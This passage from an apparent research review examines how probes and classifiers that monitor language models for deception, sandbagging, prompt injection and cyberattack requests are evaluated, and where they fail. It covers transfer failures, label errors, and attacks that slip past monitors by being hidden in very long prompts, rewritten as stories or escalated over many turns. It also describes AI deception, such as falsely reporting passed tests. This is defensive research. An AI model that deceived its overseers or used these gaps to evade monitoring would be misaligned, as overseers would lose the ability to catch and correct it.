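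½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

With lying rates of 5% under the honest instruction and 90% under the lying instruction, the instruction matches the model's behavior in 92.5% of examples. In the other 7.5%, the training label follows the instruction, which pushes the probe further towards detecting the instruction instead of the lie. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that did not state the bit, so none was a lie, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart. Such a probe can still be useful. Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Apollo Research's instruction-trained probes on held-out strategic deception.

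Training on both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of deception, and Jayabahu notes that a monitor may not have them. A team with only a few examples could use them for testing. Ten labelled lies and truths to rivals would probably be enough to distinguish a probe with an AUROC of 0.080 from one with 0.986.

### Keeping related texts apart

A split prevents overlap only if it puts all cases that share a question, template or source in the same set. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), on safety checks for text and images, groups related requests, answers, image crops and controlled variants before dividing 27,819 cases into training, development and test sets. Similarly, Checkervarty ensured that no conversation in the development set begins with the same user message as one in the test set.

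Splitting by source is a stricter test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on a mixture of datasets to detect malicious prompts. Their AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Of the 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could predict the label for these from the dataset alone. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. Datasets built in the same way may still share other cues, and Fomin warns that splitting by source then understates the drop in performance to expect in use.

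*Confidently Wrong* searches for near-duplicates using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements two texts share by the number that appear in either, and treats values of at least 0.8 as near-duplicates. If the elements are single words, "send the money to this account now" and "transfer the money to this account today" share five out of nine, which gives 0.56, so the search would miss this pair even though the meaning is almost the same. *Guarding with Judgment* also looks for runs of 13 identical tokens, which a light paraphrase can avoid.

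Strict searches for overlap can also remove useful data. The two texts of a contrast pair are near-duplicates by design, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that a stricter matching rule deleted too many harmless examples on the same topics as harmful ones. It is better to keep both texts and put them on the same side of the split.

### Checking whether a cue explains the score

Pairing test examples can also remove a cue. In three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that responds only to the prompt's topic gives both replies the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. With 590 synthetic training examples, Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.93 to 0.97 on these three sets, so they did not rely on topic alone.

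The pairs don't control for the style of the reply. In one of the three sets, which contains 400 of the 866 test conversations, the harmless reply is always a templated refusal. A probe could do well on that set by recognising refusals.

A text-only baseline shows how well examples can be classified from their words alone. It is usually a simple classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted to emphasize rare words.

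- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that such a baseline had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking. On the sentiment of texts it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations.
- On sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.97 for the baseline, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes.
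- *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict the point at which a model's reasoning commits to deception. Word-based classifiers were close to chance, while activations carried a useful signal.
- McKenzie and colleagues found that word statistics did significantly worse than their best type of probe at detecting high-stakes situations.

The word-based baseline needs plenty of training data, even if the probe was trained on only two texts, because it checks whether words alone can predict the test labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline's AUROC on toxicity was 0.90 with about 5,000 labels but 0.84 with 500. A low baseline score rules out only simple word cues, since length, layout and word order may still predict the label.

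A strong word-count baseline suggests that the probe may rely on the same words, but doesn't prove it. A cue can raise the probe's score this way only if it appears in both the training and test data. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent test, a word-count classifier could learn to pick out coding questions that mention 2024, but the two texts used to train the probe mentioned no year.

Running the baseline on a contrast that doesn't involve the unsafe property also helps. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) does this for language models playing Werewolf, a game in which some players must lie about their secret roles. Word-count classifiers separated special roles on the good side from ordinary villagers as well as or better than they separated deceptive players from honest ones. The paper therefore treats the classifiers' success as evidence that they recognise roles and does not present them as deception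 detectors.

A researcher who suspects that a detector relies on a particular cue can test this by deleting the cue. One researcher did this in a 2026 audit of a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. A tag in the prompt marked the user as free-tier, which implied that the developer would train on the conversation. Deleting the tag lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50. Deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88, so the loss of text in general could not explain the drop to 0.50.

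The author concluded that the probe was responding to the tag and not to the model's internal state. This is a single case, and deleting the tag doesn't settle the question, because the tag was the only part of the prompt that declared whether the model was being monitored. Without it, the model had no information about monitoring, so a probe that tracked a real belief would also have fallen to 0.50. A better test would be to tell the model about the monitoring in other words and see whether the probe still works.

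Deleting a cue is more informative when the property being detected remains in the text. Some of Devbunova's reformatted requests contained leftover "Answer:" fields. Removing these fields raised the share of requests that the probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%. The leftover text had partly hidden how strongly the probe responded to the format.

### When the cue is also there in deployment

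A developer might reply that a detector can rely on a cue rather than detect deception or harm itself, if the cue reliably accompanies it in real traffic. Slurs, for example, are part of what makes a text toxic, so a toxicity detector ought to respond to them. Liu's results also support matching the form of the training data to that of the traffic. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs that resemble those of AI agents, caught 82.2% and 100% of injections on two agent benchmarks at a false positive rate of 1%. Liu found no text shared between its training data and either benchmark.

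This defence holds if the cue is common among real positives and rare among real negatives, and stays that way. For a detector that relies entirely on one cue, recall is the share of positives that have the cue, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that have it. If 90% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless prompts contain a phrase, the phrase alone makes a decent detector, but recall drops to zero once attackers learn to avoid it.

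The defence fails for cues that exist only because of how researchers built the data, such as a tag in a test prompt or the layout of a benchmark. It also fails when harmless traffic has the same cue. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message that only confirmed a password change, and would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. Any developer can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic before relying on a detector. But a team that has never caught its model deceiving anyone has no real positives, so it cannot measure how many of them have the cue.

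## Performance on data unlike the training examples

Testing a detector on texts from a different source can change its score by far more than the width of its confidence interval. In the rerun of Apollo Research's deception probes, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on role-play dialogues was about 0.91 to 0.96. A role-play probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.157 on another deception dataset.

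Suppose a detector's true AUROC varies from one kind of data to another with a standard deviation of τ. A researcher tests it on *K* kinds, each with a standard error of *s*, and uses the average to predict the AUROC on a new kind. The typical error of that prediction is

√( τ²(1 + 1/*K*) + *s*²/*K* )

With τ = 0.10, *s* = 0.01 and one kind of test data, the error is 0.14. A test set 100 times as large would reduce *s* to 0.001 but leave the error at 0.14. Testing on six kinds reduces the error to 0.11, but no amount of testing reduces it below τ. A researcher with only one kind of test data can't estimate τ. The formula assumes that the new kind is a random draw from the same family as the tested ones, which is optimistic for a form of deception that nobody has seen.

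### From role-play to sandbagging

The rerun used three of Apollo Research's datasets. In the role-play set, a model plays a character with a reason to lie. In the insider-trading set, it answers questions about a trade based on a confidential tip. The set for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, contains multiple-choice answers, some of them deliberately wrong. For each of five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained one probe per dataset and tested it on the other two, for a total of 30 tests.

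| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset | Held-out dialogues from the same dataset | 0.88–0.91 on average |
| Each dataset | The other two datasets | 0.468 on average |
| Role-play | Sandbagging | 0.157–0.273, depending on the model |

The five tests in the last row pull the overall average down, but the other 25 still average only about 0.52.

AUROCs this low mean that the role-play detectors are reversed on sandbagging, mostly ranking honest replies above deceptive ones. Sampling error can't explain this, because the standard errors were at most 0.016. In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, a detector reverses when the angle between the training direction and the test direction exceeds 90 degrees, and training it on more role-play examples would make it more consistently wrong. With δ = 4, an AUROC of 0.157 corresponds to an angle of about 111 degrees.

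Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, which would give 0.73 to 0.84 on the sandbagging data. But a team can't tell from unlabelled scores whether they need flipping. If the AUROC is 0.2, five deceptive and five honest examples are enough to identify the right sign about 97% of the time in the Gaussian model, but a team may not have five deceptive examples. Flipping the sign would also lower the detector's AUROC on role-play from 0.94 to 0.06, so neither sign works for traffic that contains both role-play and sandbagging.

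The rerun has several limits. The small models read replies written by Llama-3.3-70B, so their activations reflect a model processing another model's deception. The datasets also differ in format, with free dialogue in one and multiple-choice answers in another. Held-out sandbagging AUROCs were 0.99 to 1.00 even for the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that those probes relied on some surface cue. The results do not show that Apollo Research's own probes fail on the 70B model they were built for.

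The reversal may also depend on the layer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play, tested them on sandbagging, and got an AUROC of 0.606 with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 0.157 in the rerun. They used layer 15 of 32, which had transferred best in an earlier study, while the rerun used a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model. The two setups may differ in other ways too, so the layer is only the most obvious possible explanation. Both scores are poor, but it is less certain that role-play probes are reversed on sandbagging than that they transfer badly.

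### What has to change for a test to be hard

Two datasets can differ in topic, format, the reason for lying or the model that wrote the text, and a probe may still work after one of these changes but not another. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in every test. But every lie followed the same "fiction game" prompt, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe could succeed on a new subject by detecting the prompt.

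*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests deception probes trained on identical statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The best probes scored 1.000 on held-out statements. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on an outside test set where the honest and deceptive versions also had identical replies and differed only in the system prompt. A role-play set differed more from the training examples because the scenario stayed the same and the reply changed. No probe scored above 0.706 on that set.

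Apollo Research's probe on the 70B model scored 0.964 on role-play, and the paper suggests that model size explains the gap. Size probably helps, but it may not be the full explanation. The paper's best high-stakes probes fell from above 0.99 on held-out data to below 0.78 on real conversations. McKenzie and colleagues' 70B probe had reached about 0.96 on the same conversations, but in their comparison of model sizes, the average score rose only from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion.

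*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) is the most systematic study of how probes transfer to other kinds of data, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

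They also failed on a set in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie. Probes trained on that set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. This is below chance because the training labels were the opposite of the truth, so a probe that picked up on truth would classify ordinary statements backwards.

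A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. Poor transfer between domains therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack a shared direction, because the training data may not have been varied enough to isolate it. However, the single probe had seen labelled examples from every domain in the test, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still escape broadly trained detectors. In response to similar failures, Natarajan and colleagues instead recommend a separate probe for each type of deception a developer worries about.

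Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe trained on one domain would work on another. Their measure is in effect the correlation, over the test texts, between that probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the test domain. It explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity between the two probes' directions. Training the second probe requires labels from the new domain, so the measure is more useful for explaining past failures than for forecasting new ones.

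How well probes transfer can also change when developers retrain the model. Probes trained on four of the statement types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Attacks hidden in long texts

Detectors can fail when a text is much longer than the training examples, even if the property they detect is the same. Kramár and colleagues trained cyberattack probes for Gemini on short prompts. In one test, they hid harmful requests in or around large amounts of program code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

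Averaging the scores across tokens explains much of this failure. A 100-token request makes up one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so even a very high score on those tokens hardly moves the mean. The researchers had also set the thresholds on short prompts, so some of the failure may come from thresholds that didn't suit the scores on long prompts.

Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution but causes false alarms. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. As a compromise, one of the new designs computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, with learned weights, and takes the highest of these averages.

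| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Learned weights over the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
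| Learned weights, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The second row shows that a linear probe could detect the attacks once it stopped averaging over the whole prompt, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training on long prompts and redesigning the probe both solved the length problem. The first method cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone, while the ten-token design needed no long prompts in training.

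Neither remedy helped as much with other shifts. The training data included multi-turn conversations in which an attacker starts innocently and escalates, yet the ten-token design missed a quarter of such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. But on a list of known jailbreaks it missed 2.4%, compared with 70% for the averaging probe. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks remain partly unsolved.

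These results also show that a misuse detector is much easier to test than a deception detector. Cybersecurity experts could write and label the short attacks, and the researchers could then choose how each test set differed from the training data.

### Lies the monitored model wrote itself

Probes are often trained on off-policy text, which a person or a different model wrote, rather than on-policy text, which the monitored model wrote itself. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour. AUROC fell most for deception when the domain of the data changed, and the results suggest that current deception probes may fail in real monitoring.

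*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of datasets for testing lie detectors. The lies vary in what they are about and why the model tells them, and a statement counts as a lie if the model believes it is false. According to *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), the main finding of *Liars' Bench* is that detectors don't generalize from one type of lie to another.

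One possible reason was that detectors trained on off-policy lies learn the wrong features. Hopkins and colleagues tested this in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, by collecting lies that open-weight models told in their own words. They built 12 settings that pressured models to lie and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether the assistant had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

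On-policy text was not enough to make these detectors general. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely above what the same models achieved when simply asked. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

When detectors did transfer, it was between cases that looked alike on the surface. Training on cases where a model denied being able to read pictures made of text characters helped detect cases where it played chess badly on purpose, and both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on other types of lie could hardly detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

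Larger models did well without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked directly, which leaves little reason to train a detector on these lies. That score may be too high, though, because GPT-5 assigned the final labels by judging transcripts, and two strong language models may make the same mistakes about what is a lie. The negative result covers only one fine-tuning method, which uses the model's answers, so probes on activations might still transfer better.

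### Cases where probes do transfer

High-stakes probes are the strongest example of good performance on unfamiliar data. McKenzie and colleagues tested theirs on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful answers, and the mean AUROC was above 0.91. They had no development data for two of the six, so they couldn't have tuned the probes to those. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes' recall was low, at 43%, but the best language-model monitor reached only 55%.

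GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned its particular criteria for high stakes. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers also dropped test cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. A deployed monitor has to score such cases too, and will probably do worse on them.

Checkervarty found that training a probe on examples of one kind of high-stakes situation also helps it detect other kinds. The contrast with deception may be partly because high stakes are visible in the text, as in a conversation about a failing dam, while whether a reply is a lie depends on information stored in the model, which may not appear in the text at all.

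Some deception results are also encouraging. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, not far below the 0.981 of probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. This supports training on instructed lies, which are much easier to produce.

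Two details weaken the result. The 0.918 comes from the combination of tokens that scored best on the spontaneous lies, which a developer without labels could not have identified. The same language model also generated the scenarios for both kinds of lie, and they shared a structure, with a fact in the system prompt and a question about it. Probes trained on instructed lies transferred poorly when they had to identify the type of deception, recognising 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

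At an ICML 2026 workshop, Yoo and Skapars presented work on whether a role-play probe fails because the activations lack a transferable signal or because the probe uses the wrong part of them. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They then added directions to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They trained the probe's weights only on role-play data. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe nearly matched one trained on the target dataset.

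| Target dataset | Role-play probe on all activations | 19 directions chosen by a language model | Directions chosen with target labels | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The search used the labels from four-fifths of each target dataset to choose the directions. Someone with that many labels could train on them directly and get a slightly better detector. The third results column shows how good a probe built from role-play data could be if someone already knew which directions to use, and Yoo and Skapars describe it as an upper bound.

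They also tried choosing the directions without target labels. A language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction, described the difference and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. Keeping the 19 directions with the top rating closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. On a third dataset the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing the 19 directions with the most variance did much worse on the two harder datasets, so the language model's descriptions helped. The evidence comes from one model and one source dataset.

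A related method chooses directions without using the source dataset. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a model answer questions as characters such as a whistleblower, a fact-checker or a spin doctor. They found the three directions along which the characters' activations varied most and trained probes only on those. For most pairs of datasets, including three from *Liars' Bench*, transfer improved without any target labels, though some probes got worse on their own dataset. The main model had 3 billion parameters. The individual scores are rough because the deception test sets held only 40 to 201 texts.

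### What counts as a correct label

All these scores are valid only if the test labels are right. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that correct labels exist yet for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label a reply as deceptive in this sense, someone has to judge what the model believes and wants, and they identify three ways such judgments go wrong.

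A model's deceptive behaviour may be a reflex rather than a plan. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents that Anthropic's two-text probe detected so well. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

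A model that says something false in a test may be playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. In one scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its posture and tone of voice, as a piece of fiction would. Most of the models tested rated such prompts as much less plausible than system prompts from real applications. Asked to guess who had written them, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher.

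Tests like MASK compare a model's answers with and without pressure, and rely on its belief staying the same, but a system prompt may change the belief itself. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen through most attempts to make it drop the claim. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, it almost always gave its real identity when asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues take the Qwen case as a sign that Gemini's belief had changed. If so, its false statement about itself was sincere.

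They consider five ways round these problems and find each useful but incomplete.

| Workaround | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and fiction is still ambiguous |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | This labels all unspoken deception as honest, and future models may not write their plans down |
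| Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief or to lie | Someone still has to check that the belief took hold, and training may only instil a reflex |
| Study deception that arises in realistic tasks | Actions give better evidence than words, but there are also more innocent explanations |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | They might, but without valid cases nobody can confirm it |

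Their argument is only that nobody could show whether current detectors would miss strategic deception, and a developer would want good evidence before halting a deployment because of a detector's score. They are most hopeful about agents that take actions, because an action can contradict what a model says in a way that another statement can't. EleutherAI, a research group, raises a similar concern in a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, where most of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check without considering the model's goals.

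The argument is strong against claims to detect scheming but weaker against more modest claims. For example, a developer may want to know whenever a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed, whether out of habit or deliberately, and can check the report against the logs. The three problems also do not affect detectors of cyberattack requests, because the labels depend on what the user asked for.

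Hopkins and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their own labels. When GPT-5 reviewed the original labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. In the setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier answers, 46% changed. In another setting, a star marked a wrong answer as the one to pick. The model chose that answer and gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. This response is labelled a lie, but the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice.

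### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose a share *a* of the cases labelled positive are really negative, and a share *b* of those labelled negative are really positive. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores within each true class, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will have a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5)

Random labelling errors in the test data pull a detector's score towards chance. If 15% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect detector would score about 0.85. Adding more test cases with the same error rate would narrow the confidence interval around 0.85 but wouldn't move it towards 1.

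Label errors reduce measured recall at a low false positive rate much more than they reduce measured AUROC. If 20 of 1,000 test cases labelled negative are really positive, a perfect detector still has a measured AUROC of 0.99. But a false positive rate of 1% allows only ten of the 1,000 to be flagged, and the 20 mislabelled cases score as high as the correctly labelled positives. The threshold must therefore be high enough to exclude half of the mislabelled cases, which also excludes about half of the correctly labelled positives. Measured recall is then about 50%, even though the detector makes no mistakes.

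The formula also gives the highest score a detector can reach without reproducing errors in the labels. GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's on about four in five of the 65 examples that Hopkins and colleagues checked by hand. If every disagreement were a random error by GPT-5, spread evenly over both classes, a perfect lie detector would score about 0.82. The fine-tuned detectors scored 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on, so either the human annotator made some of the errors or the detectors had learned to reproduce GPT-5's.

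Labelling errors that follow a pattern can raise a detector's measured score. Suppose 80 of 100 test cases labelled deceptive are really role-play, and none of the honest cases contain role-play. A detector that responds only to role-play ranks those 80 above every honest case, but it separates the 20 real deceptions from the honest cases no better than chance. Its measured AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90, while its AUROC on real deception is 0.50.

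## Experiments and reports that would make a result credible

A detector's reported score depends partly on which training examples, random seed and test texts were used. One experiment can measure all three effects. Wrong labels and unfamiliar kinds of data need separate checks, because repeating the experiment doesn't reveal them.

### Training draws, seeds and one test set

Suppose a researcher collects *D* separate training draws, trains *S* detectors with different seeds on each draw, and scores all of them on one test set. If the three kinds of error are independent, the variance of the average AUROC is about

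σ²(draw)/*D* + σ²(seed)/(*DS*) + σ²(test)

Here σ(draw) is the standard deviation of true AUROC between training draws, σ(seed) is the standard deviation between seeds on the same draw, and σ(test) is the standard error due to the choice of test texts. More draws shrink the first term, and more runs of any kind shrink the second. Neither shrinks the third, because all the detectors share the same test texts.

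Take σ(draw) = 0.06, σ(seed) = 0.01 and σ(test) = 0.036, which is the standard error for an AUROC of 0.95 with 20 positives and 20 negatives. With ten draws and five seeds per draw, the variance is

0.00036 + 0.000002 + 0.001296 = 0.001658

and the standard error is its square root, about 0.041. A researcher who runs five seeds on a single draw and reports only the spread over seeds would give a standard error of 0.01/√5, or 0.0045. As an estimate of how well the recipe works, that average really has a standard error of 0.070, about 16 times as large.

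| Training draws | Seeds per draw | Positives and negatives, each | Standard error from the spread of scores | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.0045 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.0014 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

Running more seeds shrinks the reported error without reducing the real error. Even with ten draws, the spread of scores is less than half the real error, because it leaves out the error from the shared test set. The researcher has to calculate that error separately, for example with the Hanley–McNeil formula, and add it.

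The formula slightly overstates the standard error, because some of the test error is specific to each detector and averages out. If the test errors of any two detectors had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error with ten draws and five seeds would be 0.034 instead of 0.041. The estimate of σ(draw) is also rough. If ten draws have a standard deviation of 0.06, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.04 to 0.11, assuming a normal distribution.

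A team that follows the recipe with one handful of examples and one seed will typically measure an AUROC that differs from the recipe's average by √(0.0036 + 0.0001 + 0.0013), or about 0.07. Most of that is a real difference in quality, so a good average offers only limited reassurance to a team with one handful.

Error bars in the same chart can measure different things. Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models. They based the probes' error bars on variation in which of 100 seeds they would select, and the language models' bars on the limited size of the test set. The researchers explain this and argue that the two kinds of detector face different sources of variance. But the probes' scores also depend on which texts are in the test set, so their bars are too narrow to compare with the language models' bars.

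### Three claims that need different evidence

The design above tests whether a recipe works on average. The evidence is a set of scores from many training draws, with every setting either fixed in advance or chosen by a rule that is part of the recipe.

Testing whether one particular detector works requires a different experiment. Its training examples and seed are already fixed, so the first two terms of the formula drop out and only the test error of 0.036 remains. Ten more training draws would provide no information about this detector, while four times as many test texts would halve the error. The researchers also have to leave the detector unchanged throughout the test. Jayabahu scored truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B under 14 system prompts. One probe, trained once and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. When Jayabahu retrained the probe for each prompt, the range was 0.080 to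 1.000. Much of the variation in the second range came from retraining, which someone who saw only that range might mistake for a change the prompts had made in what the model represents.

To show that a detector is fit to deploy, a report needs a threshold, an estimate of the base rate, tests on the traffic the detector will see, and a judgment of how much harm false alarms and misses do. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends choosing a metric based on whether users decide on each case separately or have a fixed number of flags to give out, and whether they know the threshold. A team that can review 100 conversations a day would want the precision and recall of its 100 highest-scoring conversations. If a team instead blocks each flagged request automatically, it would want the net benefit at its threshold, which is the number of correct flags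 minus the number of false alarms, with false alarms weighted by their relative harm. The paper lists AUROC among the metrics for uncertain thresholds, so AUROC suits an early comparison of detector recipes better than a decision to deploy.

One of these claims can be true of a detector while another is false. A training recipe that produces mediocre detectors on average may still produce an excellent one, and a large enough test can confirm that it is excellent. But that detector may be useless in deployment if only one conversation in a million is positive.

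### What to report

A paper on a few-example detector should include nine things.

1. Every labelled example that influenced the detector, including those used to choose the layer, the stopping point or the threshold. Otherwise the detector seems to need fewer labels than it does. A very small training set can appear in full. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) prints both question pairs behind one of its probes, so readers can check them for accidental cues.

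2. How the researchers chose the examples, who or what wrote them, and how many versions they tried. Small changes of wording can matter, and a summary such as "contrastive instructions" hides them. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, one of Apollo Research's probes copies an earlier training setup almost exactly but replaces "untruthful" with "dishonest" in the instructions.

3. The score for every training draw, including the worst. Scores varied widely between prompt pairs for Natarajan and colleagues, and anyone who uses their recipe with one pair gets one of those scores, not the average.

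4. The number of test positives and negatives from each source. A total can hide a tiny group. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, tested a waste-sorting camera on 31 photographs, only two of which showed glass, and they treat their results for glass as tentative.

5. Confidence intervals, with a statement of what varied. A standard conference checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints, asks authors to name the source of variability, such as the data split or the initial weights, and to say whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Jayabahu does this for a result of 0.006 ± 0.005, noting that the second figure describes three training runs and is not a confidence interval.

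6. Recall at a threshold that the researchers fixed before scoring the test set, with the false positive rate they then observed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. The units matter too. Recall there is the share of whole agent runs, while the false positive rate is the share of single neutral turns. If a harmless run has 20 turns with independent errors, a rate of 1% per turn gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

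7. Simple baselines, such as word counts, a direct question to the model and a difference-of-means probe. They show whether the new detector adds anything. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a difference-of-means probe among its baselines for deception. It also trains a new probe on half of each evaluation dataset and tests it on the other half, which gives a rough idea of how much the activations would allow.

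8. A test on a dataset of another kind that played no part in any choice. Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *When Stillness Looks Fake*, found that nearly all of 16 deepfake detectors gave real people higher fake scores when they stopped talking. A widely used training benchmark has a similar pattern, because its fakes tend to move their mouths less, and its test portion shares the pattern. Classifiers with almost identical scores on that benchmark differed in how strongly they penalised silence, and choosing between them with benchmark data alone did not reliably find the less biased one.

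9. The label and score of every test case, for every detector. With these, readers can calculate recall at another threshold, group cases by source or compare two detectors on the same texts. The paper should include them from the start. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, of which 1,669 did not. Researchers can release scores even when the texts are too dangerous to publish.

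Most of these items take little work once the experiment is done. Extra training draws and the untouched dataset take substantial work, but a paper without them can still be useful if its claim is narrow enough.

### What existing guidance leaves out

Researchers who study privacy attacks report recall at very low false positive rates, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They do this because an attack that reliably exposes one person in a thousand is serious even if it does no better than chance on everyone else, though its AUROC would look unimpressive. Detectors of rare misbehaviour need the same kind of reporting. But recall at a 0.1% false positive rate doesn't show how many negatives were used to set the threshold, how many positives were used to measure recall, or whether training on a different handful of examples would have produced a similar detector.

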